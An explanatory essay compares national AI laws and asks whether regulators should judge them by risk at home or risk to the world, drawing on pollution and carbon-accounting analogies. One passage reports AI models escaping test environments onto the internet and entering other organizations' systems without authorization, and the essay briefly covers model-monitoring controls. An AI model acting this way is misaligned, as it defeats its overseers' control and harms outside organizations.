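# Judging a national AI regime by its effect on the rest of the world

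## National AI regimes and the ways they reach other countries

A national AI regime is everything a country uses to govern artificial intelligence: its laws, the official bodies that apply them, its agreements with developers, and its policies on which models and chips may leave the country. The European Union counts as one regime because its AI law binds all member states directly. Governments write these rules mostly with their own residents in mind, but AI companies sell to customers in many countries, can train a model in one country and run it in another, and sometimes publish their models for anyone to download. A rule that reduces danger in the country that adopts it can also reduce danger elsewhere, or it can shift it to other countries.

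A national AI regime can be judged by its effect on risk at home or by its net effect on risk to everyone in the world. These two standards can lead to opposite rankings of the same two laws. The choice between them matters most for the few governments with leading AI companies based in their countries.

### Frontier AI and the countries that host it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a chemistry experiment. Lawmakers use the computing power that goes into training as a stand-in for a model's abilities, because nobody can measure those before the model exists. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold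 for the riskiest models is 10²⁵, ten times lower, and the European Commission is reviewing it. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as the technology advances, so SB 53 requires a state agency to reconsider its definitions every year.

Few countries have companies above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations because training at that scale is expensive. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips running for three months, and cost about $140 million at two dollars per chip-hour. Newer chips lower that cost, but developers also pay for experiments, failed runs, data and staff, and the leading companies now train well above the threshold.

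Training a frontier AI model takes advanced chips, a great deal of electricity in one place and experienced engineers, as well as money. A handful of mostly American companies design the best chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. Engineers who have worked on large training runs tend to work where the leading laboratories already are. In late 2026 the leading developers are American, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the front. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are their closest competitors, although US export controls have limited their access to advanced chips since October 2022. Firms elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, have built capable models on smaller budgets. Most countries therefore import frontier AI. Their governments can set conditions on its sale and use, but they have little control over how a foreign company trains it.

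### Risks that cross borders

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, lasting societal breakdown or loss of human control over AI. Statutes set a much lower threshold. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not specify where the victims must live, so sixty deaths in Lagos would count.

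In a case of misuse, the company that built the model, the person who uses it to design a pathogen and the people who fall ill can be in three different countries, and a contagious disease would soon spread to more. Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of its developer and user and they cannot stop it. Small incidents of a related kind have already happened. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed test incidents. None of these was a catastrophe, but a model with internet access can reach a server in another country as easily as a domestic one.

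AI could also lead to conflict between states without any malfunction or crime. A system might give one government a decisive military advantage, or lead a rival that fears such an advantage to strike early. The laws that govern AI developers barely address this risk. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. A regime affects this risk mostly indirectly, by influencing what other governments believe and do.

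### The EU, US and Chinese regimes in late 2026

The EU has one broad law, the AI Act, in force since August 2024. According to the European Commission, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and sets conditions for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, though the EU has postponed those conditions to December 2027 and later. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company behind a model with systemic risk must notify the AI Office, a part of the Commission, and must assess and mitigate the risks. The Commission applies these duties to open-source models as well. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office can demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, require corrections and impose fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have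 until August 2027 to comply. The Act covers companies "inside and outside the EU", in the Commission's words, if they place a model on the EU market. This includes American and Chinese developers, but only through their European business. A company that trains a model in Texas and does not offer it in Europe has no duties under the rules for general-purpose models.

The United States has no comparable federal law, but California (September 2025), New York (final version March 2026) and Illinois (July 2026) have passed laws that fill part of the gap. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three. All put their heaviest duties on companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for identifying and managing catastrophic risk, and must report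 serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials the means to check it. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the state's Department of Financial Services will write the rules and enforce them. Illinois goes furthest by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and few developers could give up a market of that size.

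Washington relies on voluntary promises. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government early access to their models; Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) notes that the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30. On September 29 came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI of any kind. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. (The White House has since listed xAI under the name of SpaceX.) The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino sets out:

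- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning how far it acts as its developers intend, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

The original text had no dates, but in early December the six companies agreed to some, according to a White House statement cited in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.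 Nothing sets a date for the auditors to finish, so a company can meet the December deadline on auditing by signing a contract. The White House announced no means of enforcement, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), which takes the phrase "morally binding" from Trump. The accord could still have a wide reach, because these companies serve the same models to customers abroad, and a control that works during training protects those customers too.

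China's rules focus on content. The main text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids output that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity, along with discriminatory and false content. Under Article 17, a company whose service could shape public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Because companies register before they launch, registration works much like a license. Further rules, in force since September 2025, require labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The Measures have no computing threshold and no counterpart to California's list of catastrophic incidents, although a non-binding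 framework that a Chinese standards committee first published in 2024 discusses loss of control. Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China and exempts developers who offer nothing to that public, so a Chinese company that released a model only to foreign users would have no obligations under them.

### Spillovers, baselines and the five channels

A sound rule can look better at home than it does from across the border. Suppose a river flows from one country into another, and ten tanneries in the downstream country each discharge 10 tonnes of waste into it a year, for a total of 100 tonnes. The downstream country limits each plant to 4 tonnes. Seven tanneries comply, and three move upriver across the border and continue to discharge 10 tonnes each. The downstream government now counts 28 tonnes from plants within its borders and announces a cut of 72%. But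 the river as a whole still receives 58 tonnes, a cut of only 42%. The people upriver live with 30 tonnes they did not have before, and the current carries some of that waste back to the country that passed the rule.

The waste that the rule sends upriver is a spillover, an effect of one country's policy on people in other countries. Spillovers can also be good. If the upriver government had copied the limit, its own older factories would have become cleaner too.

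Measuring a spillover requires a baseline, which is what would have happened without the policy. This may differ from what happened before the policy. Suppose the owners of two of the three departing tanneries had already decided to move upriver for cheaper land. Then 20 of the 30 tonnes of waste would have ended up upriver without the rule, and the rule accounts for only the other 10.

The baseline is harder to establish for AI because no one can observe what would have happened without a given law. According to the opening findings of SB 53, for example, the major developers had already adopted and published frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently. The law's effect is therefore only what the legal duty adds, which might include fuller reports or frameworks that companies would otherwise have dropped when they became inconvenient. The White House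 accord raises the same difficulty, because some of the six companies might have hired outside evaluators without it.

A regime can change risk in the rest of the world through five channels:

- AI activity that stays in the country becomes safer or more dangerous under its rules, and foreigners who use the resulting models, or suffer from their failures, share in the change.
- Displacement occurs when development or deployment moves to another country because of the rules, as the three tanneries did.
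- Rules spread when companies apply one country's standards to their customers everywhere or when other governments copy them, a pattern known as the Brussels effect where the rules come from the EU.
- Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, take the results of their home country's rules, or of its lack of them, to users all over the world.
- Rival governments respond to what they see, and may speed up their own AI programs, slow them down or adopt safeguards of their own.

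## Risk produced at home, risk borne at home and risk to the world

A government that promises its AI law will reduce risk may mean any of three things: that AI activity on its territory will become less dangerous, whoever would be harmed; that its residents will be safer, wherever the danger comes from; or that the total risk to people everywhere will fall. The phrase "domestic risk" can refer to either of the first two, but a law can reduce one without changing the other.

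*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Expected harm multiplies the two, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts as 1,000 expected deaths.

### Two domestic yardsticks

California's SB 53 addresses risk where it is produced and counts victims in any country. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in AGORA's copy of the text, covers a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. If a San Francisco laboratory that sells only to customers in Brazil improves its safeguards, the risk produced in California falls, but Californians are hardly any safer.

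China's rules for generative AI, by contrast, can protect people at home without reducing the risk to the rest of the world. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) translates Article 20, under which the internet regulator has other agencies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules. Blocking a dangerous American chatbot would make people in mainland China safer, but the chatbot would be as dangerous as before to everyone else, and Chinese developers would have changed nothing.

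The EU's AI Act also aims mainly at risk borne at home. Article 1, in AGORA's copy, gives the Act's purpose as protection against the "harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". The Act even covers systems that nobody sells in Europe, if people use their output there. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives the example of a European company that hires a foreign contractor to help it recruit staff. Any AI system the contractor uses for the job must comply. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that British law cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom.

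Some activity can escape both kinds of law. Climate policy has a well-known version of this problem. *Fairness in Emissions Accounting* (Düvel and García-Portela, 2026) illustrates it with two countries, one that taxes the carbon its factories emit and another that counts the carbon in what its residents buy. A factory that moves from the first country to the second and sells its goods back pays in neither. Similarly, if one country regulated only the training of AI models and another only their sale, a company could train in the second, sell in the first and have no duties under either law.

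Climate researchers call the two methods production-based and consumption-based accounting. As a policy brief from T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advises the G20, points out, both give the same total for the world. But they give different totals for each country. According to Turner (2020), Britain's emissions fell by 35% between 1997 and 2016 when measured by what the country produced, but by only 10% when measured by what its people consumed. The parallel with AI is loose, because neither method measures who suffers from the warming, but the British figures show that two honest accounts of the same country can differ widely.

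### The accounting identity

The global yardstick needs a way to add up effects at home and abroad without missing any or counting any twice. One way is to split the total into five terms, one for each of the channels introduced above:

G = H + D + S + M + R

G is the regime's net effect on the world. Every term is a change in expected worldwide harm relative to the baseline, so a negative value means less risk.

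- H is the change that would follow if all the activity that the country would have hosted anyway stayed there, under the new rules. It includes harm to foreigners.
- D, displacement, is the further change because some of that activity moves abroad.
- S is the further change from the spread of the rules to other countries.
- M is the further change from open-weight models that developers release, or hold back, because of the regime.
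- R is the further change from what rival governments do in response.

The tanneries from the previous section show how the terms work. If all ten had stayed and obeyed the limit of 4 tonnes each, the river's yearly total would have dropped from 100 tonnes to 40, so H is −60. The three that moved upriver discharge 10 tonnes each instead of 4, so D is +18. With no other effects, G is −42. The government counted a drop of 72 tonnes, which is larger than the drop in H, because its count left out everything the three departed plants discharge, including the 4 tonnes each would have been allowed.

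An error in the baseline does not always distort the two scores equally. If two of the three tanneries would have moved even without the rule, the home country would have had only eight plants. Its own count then falls by 52 tonnes, from 80 to 28, instead of by 72. H becomes −48 and D becomes +6, but G is still −42, because those two plants each discharge 10 tonnes upriver whatever their reason for moving.

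The five terms always add up to G because each measures the change from adding one more channel, but their sizes depend on the order in which the channels are added. Suppose the upriver government copies the limit, and ignore its older factories. If displacement is added first, D is +18, and the copied limit then removes those 18 tonnes, so S is −18. If copying is added first, there are no new plants upriver for the limit to affect, so S is zero. The three tanneries then face the same limit upriver as they did at home, so D is also zero. G is −60 either way. A government that wanted credit for its influence abroad would prefer the first order, because S is then −18 instead of zero.

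Risk borne at home is the part of all five terms that falls on residents. If a catastrophe would strike every country equally hard, a country with 5% of the world's people bears about 5% of G, and a regime that makes the world safer also makes the country's own residents safer. A regime can lower risk borne at home while raising risk to the world, or the reverse, only when harm falls unevenly across countries.

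### Four regimes on which the yardsticks disagree

| Regime | Risk produced at home | Risk borne at home | Risk to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules drive out the only developer | Falls to almost nothing | Depends on what comes back across the border | Rises if the new host is worse than the old one was without the rules |
| A country without developers passes a law that many others copy | Stays near zero | Falls somewhat if the law works | Falls a lot if the law works |
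| A law protects residents but permits dangerous exports | Changes little | Falls | Changes little, or rises |
| Lax rules keep a careful developer ahead of a careless one | Rises | Could go either way | Falls if the lead prevents something worse |

In the first case the government can truthfully report that its territory no longer produces any frontier AI risk. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which discusses taxes on AI companies, warns that without coordination "mobile firms may simply shift where they train and run models". The effect on the world then depends on where the developer goes. If the new host supervises it as loosely as the old one did before the law, the law has driven away an industry and achieved nothing. If the new host has weaker security or less capable officials, the law has made things worse. Residents keep some protection if the law also covers imports, as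 the EU's does, but conditions of sale don't protect them from a pathogen that someone designs and releases abroad.

In a country without developers, by contrast, H and D are close to zero, and a government that looked only at the risk produced on its territory would see no reason to legislate. Yet nearly all of a law's effect could lie in S. The EU has some developers, but fewer than the size of its market would suggest, and Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) conclude in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that if its rules spread, getting them right becomes "a matter of global importance". If a rule instead ties up a company's safety staff in useless paperwork, every country that copies it adds to the damage, and S is positive.

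The export case is close to current European law. After negotiators agreed on the AI Act, Mher Hakobyan of Amnesty International objected that they had not banned the export of systems that would be illegal in the EU, such as those for social scoring, and called this "a dangerous double standard". EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, made the same complaint. A ban that applies only within the EU benefits Europeans but not people in the importing country, who are worse off if the company makes up for its lost European sales by selling more to their government. Social scoring harms people's rights but is far from a catastrophe. However, a law with the same gap would also let a company export a model that could help with a biological weapon, and then it might not protect residents for long either.

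Lax rules are the hardest case to judge because the argument for preferring them to stricter ones rests on several assumptions. Stricter rules must actually slow the careful developer down, the developer must stay careful without them, and the careless rival must be likely to do serious damage if it gets ahead. If all of this holds, lax rules raise the risk produced at home but still make the world safer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the argument, arguing that in both the near and the medium term deregulation fails to make a country more secure and adds to the risk for everyone. If it is right, lax rules score badly on risk produced at home, risk borne at home and risk to the world.

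### Design, effort and results

People who agree on a standard can still disagree about what to apply it to. They can judge a regime's design, meaning what the rules would achieve if companies and officials followed them. They can judge the effort of its makers, given the power and information they had. Or they can judge its results. If a small country drafts an excellent law hoping that others will copy it, and none do, the design and effort are good but S is zero.

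Pandemic preparedness offers a warning about confusing these kinds of risk. The Global Health Security Index, first published in late 2019, shortly before COVID-19 arrived, scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* compared the scores with how countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, performed, and found that the index had overrated some high scorers and underrated some low ones. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* adds that Jamaica and Fiji, which the index placed among the least prepared countries, had nearly eliminated the virus by June 2020, when the United States and Britain were among the worst hit.

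Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the relationship between preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths reversed over time in the larger EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths (−0.55). Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend such indices on different grounds. They argue that the scores show where a country has gaps to fill and were not designed to forecast deaths. Outcomes also depend on political leadership and public trust, for which countries cannot hold one another to account. And a country with a good health system counts its deaths more completely, which can make its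 results look worse.

AI regulators will run into the same counting problem. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the number rises, AI may have become more dangerous, or companies may have become better at noticing and reporting incidents.

Catastrophes are so rare that whether one occurs is weak evidence about a regime. If a law cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of avoiding one for ten years rises from about 82% to about 90%. A decade without a catastrophe is the most likely outcome either way, and a disaster in year three would not prove that the law was useless. The identity therefore uses expected harm, estimated before the event. Incidents and near misses still matter as evidence for revising the estimate. It would be unfair to blame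 legislators for not knowing in 2025 what everyone learned in 2027, but their successors should use the newer evidence when they decide whether to keep the law.

### When two countries' rules produce one outcome

Suppose a developer is considering an expensive testing program. If only country A required testing, the developer would run a limited version that reduces expected harm by 20 units. If only country B required it, the developer would do even less testing and reduce expected harm by 10. If both required it, the full program would be worth the money and would reduce expected harm by 60. How much of that 60-unit reduction is due to A?

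The usual way to assign credit is to compare the world with A's law to the world without it. Without A the reduction would be 10, so A's law accounts for 50. By the same reasoning B's law accounts for 40, and the two governments can claim 90 units of risk reduction between them when the total is only 60. The method can also assign too little credit. If either law alone would have produced the full program, removing one of them changes nothing, and neither government gets any credit. *Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) gives an example with harm instead of benefit, in which ten people each publish a copy of the same dangerous AI model and each can say that the other nine would have done the damage anyway.

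Sempere recommends the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could have acted. If A acts first it adds 20, and if it acts second it adds 50, so its share is 35. B's share is the average of 10 and 40, which is 25. The two shares add up to 60, the total that A and B produce together. By this method, each of the ten publishers is responsible for a tenth of the damage.

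*Causal Attribution Bounds* (Weitze, 2025) shows that a defensible method must credit each cause with what it achieves alone, but can divide the joint effect in any proportion. In the testing example, A achieves 20 alone, B achieves 10, and the remaining 30 are joint. A's share can therefore be anywhere from 20 to 50, and B's from 10 to 40. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, which is one reasonable choice among many, but Weitze would report the whole range.

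The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a participant. If a developer adopts a safeguard only because the United States and the EU both insist on it, each gets half the credit. Counting the EU's 27 member states separately, and treating each as indispensable, reduces the American share to 1/28.

If country B passes a law because country A did so first, the law depends on both A's example and the votes of B's legislators. The identity includes B's law in A's S, while B counts it in its own H. Both scores fairly reflect what would have happened otherwise, but adding up all countries' scores to find out how much safer the world has become would count B's law twice.

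Responsibility for harm from an exported model is just as hard to assign, because the country that allowed the export and the country that let people use the model both contributed. Düvel and García-Portela find the same problem with producers and consumers of carbon-intensive goods, and conclude that causation alone is not enough to assign responsibility to one or the other. They ask instead who could have known about the harm and who could have avoided it. For AI, this would often point to the developer's home government, which may have seen test results that an importing country never received.

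A government deciding whether to pass a law needs to know only what its own decision will change, not its share of the credit. That change is 50 units if B's law is already in place and 20 if B will never act. As Weitze notes, the best decision can be clear even when attribution is not. But two actors who each reason this way can miss a better joint outcome. Sempere gives the example of two donors who can fund a project worth 15 together or separate projects worth 10 each. If both are already funding the joint project, a donor who switches alone lowers the total from 15 to 10, although switching together would raise it to 20. Two regulators who both spend their budgets on testing the same model can get stuck in the same way, and they will get out of it only by talking to each other.

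### The case for each yardstick

The best argument for a domestic yardstick is that officials can use it. *Emissions Responsibility Accounting*, a paper from Imperial College London, explains that climate treaties count emissions by territory because the figures are accurate and comparable, and because each state has legal control over what happens within its borders. AI regulators can likewise inspect a laboratory in their own country and order changes, and voters can hold them responsible if they fail to. Their legal mandate usually favours a domestic yardstick too, as the first article of the AI Act does.

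But an accurate number can measure the wrong thing, as the British emissions figures show. Governments also control more of their effect abroad than the argument suggests. They decide whether a dangerous model may leave the country, and they can write laws that others will find easy to adopt, as Caputo and colleagues urge Britain to do. The mandate to protect residents is a reason to measure all the risk they bear, including risk from abroad, and gives little support to counting only the risk produced at home. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even well-governed states remain exposed through shared infrastructure, data flows and supply chains. The next section covers the moral and legal question of whether a regulator should also count harm that never reaches its own residents.

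Supporters of the global yardstick point out that the worst AI harms would cross borders, and that a gain at home may only have moved the danger elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both problems among the reasons why AI is hard for countries to govern separately. A careful estimate of the risk to residents does include worldwide catastrophes, as a defender of the domestic yardstick can answer, because these would kill residents too. But it includes only the residents' share of the harm. If a country with 1% of the world's people counts only its own share of the benefit, it will weigh one hundredth of what its law achieves against the law's full cost, and will turn down many safeguards that are well worth having.

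The more serious objection is that D, S, M and R are mostly guesses. A government can justify almost any policy, including having no safeguards at all, by claiming a large enough effect on a rival, and no auditor can check the claim. The global yardstick therefore needs rules about evidence that a domestic count doesn't need, such as publishing a range for each term and the reasons behind it. Dropping the uncertain terms would make the score no more objective, because it would set them all to zero, which is also a guess and is unlikely to be right for a country whose companies sell AI to most of the world.

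## Should a national regulator count harm to foreigners?

Even a regulator that could measure its effects abroad would have to decide how much weight to give the people who live there. Economists call this a question of standing, meaning whose gains and losses count in a cost-benefit analysis. The analysis can't settle this question, because the analyst has to decide whom to include before adding up the gains and losses.

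### When the answer changes the decision

Suppose an AI rule would cost a country $400 billion and cut by 1 in 10,000 the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. That is 800,000 fewer expected deaths. US agencies value preventing one death at a little over $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

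At $10 million a life, the rule is worth $8 trillion to the world. A country with 4% of the world's population, roughly the American share, would count only 32,000 of the expected deaths and $320 billion of the benefit if it ignored harm to foreigners. The global benefit is 20 times the rule's cost, but the domestic benefit is less than the cost.

If the rule cut the risk by 1 in 1,000 instead, the benefit at home would be $3.2 trillion and the rule would pass both tests. The rule breaks even at a cut of 1 in 8,000 under the domestic test and 1 in 200,000 under the global test, so the choice of test matters only for cuts between those two. The choice matters much more when harm falls mainly abroad. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, only one in a thousand of them in the country, cutting its probability by 1 in 1,000 would be worth $8 trillion to the world but only $8 billion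 at home, a fiftieth of the rule's cost.

### Equal worth and duties to compatriots

The simplest argument for the global test has two premises. Every person's life matters equally, and a government should choose the policy that does the most good for everyone whose life matters. Sunstein, in *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice*, starts from the first premise and takes the second from John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to be as impartial as a disinterested spectator. Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, admits that hardly any country follows this principle; the British, for example, do not think they owe the people of Ethiopia what they owe one another.

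Critics usually accept the first premise and attack the second. A doctor can believe that all patients are equally valuable and still owe more to her own. In *On Nationality* (1995), the political philosopher David Miller defends a similar view of nations. He argues that people who share a nationality have a relationship that is valuable in itself, and that giving one another some priority is part of that relationship, as it is part of friendship. But he also holds that everyone has basic rights that foreigners must respect. His view lets a government put its own citizens' jobs and pensions first, but gives it much less support for ignoring deaths abroad from an activity it permits.

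Robert Goodin argues in his 1988 article *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* that special duties to compatriots are general duties to all people, divided among states because each can look after its own population better than everyone could look after everyone. A beach has a lifeguard for the same reason. If this division of labor leaves some people without protection, the general duty to them remains. In the case of frontier AI, Chad's government can block a chatbot or improve its disease surveillance, but it cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, and only American authorities can make the developer fix the model. Goodin's theory therefore gives the host government a duty to foreigners on this risk, although it seems at first to favor a domestic test.

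### The duty not to harm

Someone who thinks rich countries owe no foreign aid can still object to a factory that poisons a well across the border. The argument from harm requires only that a state shares responsibility for dangerous activities it knowingly permits on its territory, and that people abroad have not agreed to bear the danger. Sunstein relies on this narrower principle when he discusses policy, writing that if one nation harms another, "it should take that harm into account in deciding ..."

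A government that has seen a model's test results and could have required a fix can't easily deny sharing responsibility for the model's misuse, even if a terrorist does the harm and the government only fails to stop it. A harder problem is that almost everything a country permits puts some foreigners at risk, including every international flight. The duty can't forbid all such risks, so it has to be a duty of reasonable care, and deciding what is reasonable still means weighing foreign lives against domestic costs. A natural standard is to take the precautions the state would require if all the potential victims were its own residents. That would give foreigners full weight for harm that comes from the country's own AI industry.

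The duty covers less than the global yardstick does. It applies most clearly to H, the change in harm from activity that stays in the country, and to dangerous models that developers release to users abroad. It barely applies to S, the spread of rules to other countries, because a country without AI developers harms nobody by failing to write a law that others might copy. Displacement is an intermediate case. A government that drives a developer abroad contributes to what happens next, but the developer and its new host have more control over it.

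### Affected foreigners and the state as trustee

Unlike voters, foreigners can't punish a regulator who exposes them to danger. Benvenisti and Shlomo Agon (2017), in *Law of Strangers*, describe this as an accountability gap, in which states make decisions that affect strangers to whom they do not answer politically. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, this is unworkable. Who is affected depends on which option the government chooses, so nobody can list the voters in advance, and for frontier AI the list might include all of humanity.

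US law already gives foreign countries notice and a hearing, though not a vote, on some pollution that affects them. Under the Clean Air Act, when American pollution endangers health in another country, that country's representatives may appear at hearings on the plan to control it, as long as their country gives the United States similar rights. AI regulators could do the same. Foreigners might not always ask for stricter rules, since a patient in a country with few doctors may prefer to have a capable medical model sooner.

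Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, bases a theory of the state on a similar idea. Benvenisti compares the old view of sovereignty to owning a large estate separated from its neighbors by rivers or deserts. States now live more like families in a crowded apartment building, so a government should act as a trustee for humanity as well as for its own citizens. Benvenisti (2011) argues that, at a minimum, a government must consider the interests of outsiders affected by its policies, even if no treaty requires it.

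One objection to trusteeship is that colonial powers also claimed to act for humanity. Benvenisti answers in Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013) that trusteeship gives foreigners a voice in a state's decisions but does not license any state to intervene in another's affairs. A more practical weakness is that a government could easily satisfy a duty to consider foreigners by publishing an estimate of deaths abroad and declaring that it had considered them, without changing its policy.

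### Reciprocity

Reciprocity is the one argument that appeals to a country's self-interest. Suppose two countries host all the world's frontier AI developers, each has 4% of the world's people, and each is considering the $400 billion rule from the first example. If both adopt it, each pays $400 billion and gets $640 billion of safety at home, for a net gain of $240 billion. If only one adopts it, each country gets $320 billion of safety, so the adopter loses $80 billion and the other country gains $320 billion, more than if both had adopted it. Regulators who count only their own residents will therefore both decline, and neither country will gain anything. If each regulator also counted the other country's residents, both would adopt the rule.

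The reciprocity argument gives a country reason to count harm only to people whose governments can do something in return, and most governments have no frontier developers to restrain. Chad, for example, can reciprocate a little on carbon but hardly at all on frontier AI. Even when another country can reciprocate, there is no guarantee that it will. American economists and lawyers have argued over this point for more than a decade in the case of carbon.

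### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used it to decide whether fuel standards and power-plant rules are worth their cost. A ton emitted in Ohio does most of its damage outside the United States, so the estimate depends heavily on whether it includes harm to foreigners.

In 2010 an interagency group under President Barack Obama chose a global value for the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, with estimates from $5 to $65 a ton. The group put the American share of the damage at 7 to 10% in one economic model and at 23% if damage is proportional to national income (Gayer and Viscusi 2016, *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits*). A global estimate of $21 a ton would therefore fall to between about $1.50 and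 $4.80 if it counted only harm to the United States. Donald Trump's first administration switched to the domestic number, and Joe Biden's went back to the global one (Sunstein 2021, *Climate Change Cosmopolitanism*). By the end of Biden's term the figure was $190 a ton (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*), although much of that increase came from newer damage estimates and a lower discount rate.

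Gayer and Viscusi make the most detailed case for counting only domestic benefits. Cost-benefit analysts normally count benefits to the population that pays for a policy. A state government that cleans up a river has no reason to count benefits to people downstream in the next state unless the federal government pays it to, and no world government pays the United States to cut emissions. The executive order that governs federal regulation refers to "the American people," and the Clean Air Act to "the Nation's air resources." Gayer and Viscusi could find only one earlier federal analysis that counted foreigners, a 1980 study of uranium mills that included Canadians and Mexicans.

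They illustrate the stakes with the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's proposed limits on power-plant emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put its climate benefits in 2030 at $30 billion. The American share was $2.1 billion to $6.9 billion, less than the estimated cost of $7.3 billion. The case for the plan didn't depend on counting benefits to foreigners, because the EPA also expected large health benefits from cleaner air. Whether to count foreigners nearly did affect a decision in 2015, when the US Forest Service studied whether to allow new coal mines in Colorado. It wrote that allowing them was acceptable if only Americans counted, but that doing nothing might be better if everyone did. It proposed to go ahead. A year later it dropped the domestic estimates but still recommended approving the mines, after lowering its estimate of the emissions.

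Howard and Schwartz tell that story in *Think Global*, a 2017 reply to Gayer and Viscusi. They note that the same executive order tells agencies to "assess all costs and benefits," and that section 115 of the Clean Air Act requires action when US emissions endanger people in countries that offer reciprocal protection. They also doubt that anyone can isolate a domestic share, because damage abroad returns through trade, migration, disease and conflict. The interagency group called its own domestic range "highly speculative." The domestic share of the harm from most AI catastrophes would be hard to isolate for the same reason.

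The two sides also implicitly disagree about whether a cut in emissions is a gift to foreigners or a way to stop injuring them. Gayer and Viscusi treat it as a public good that Americans buy and foreigners enjoy for free. Howard and Schwartz call it a correction of damage for which the United States is responsible, emphasizing that the country has emitted more carbon than any other. The distinction matters because a giver may decide how generous to be, but the usual rule is that someone causing an injury can't discount the victims because they live elsewhere. AI safeguards that make a country's own models less dangerous are more like stopping an injury than giving a gift.

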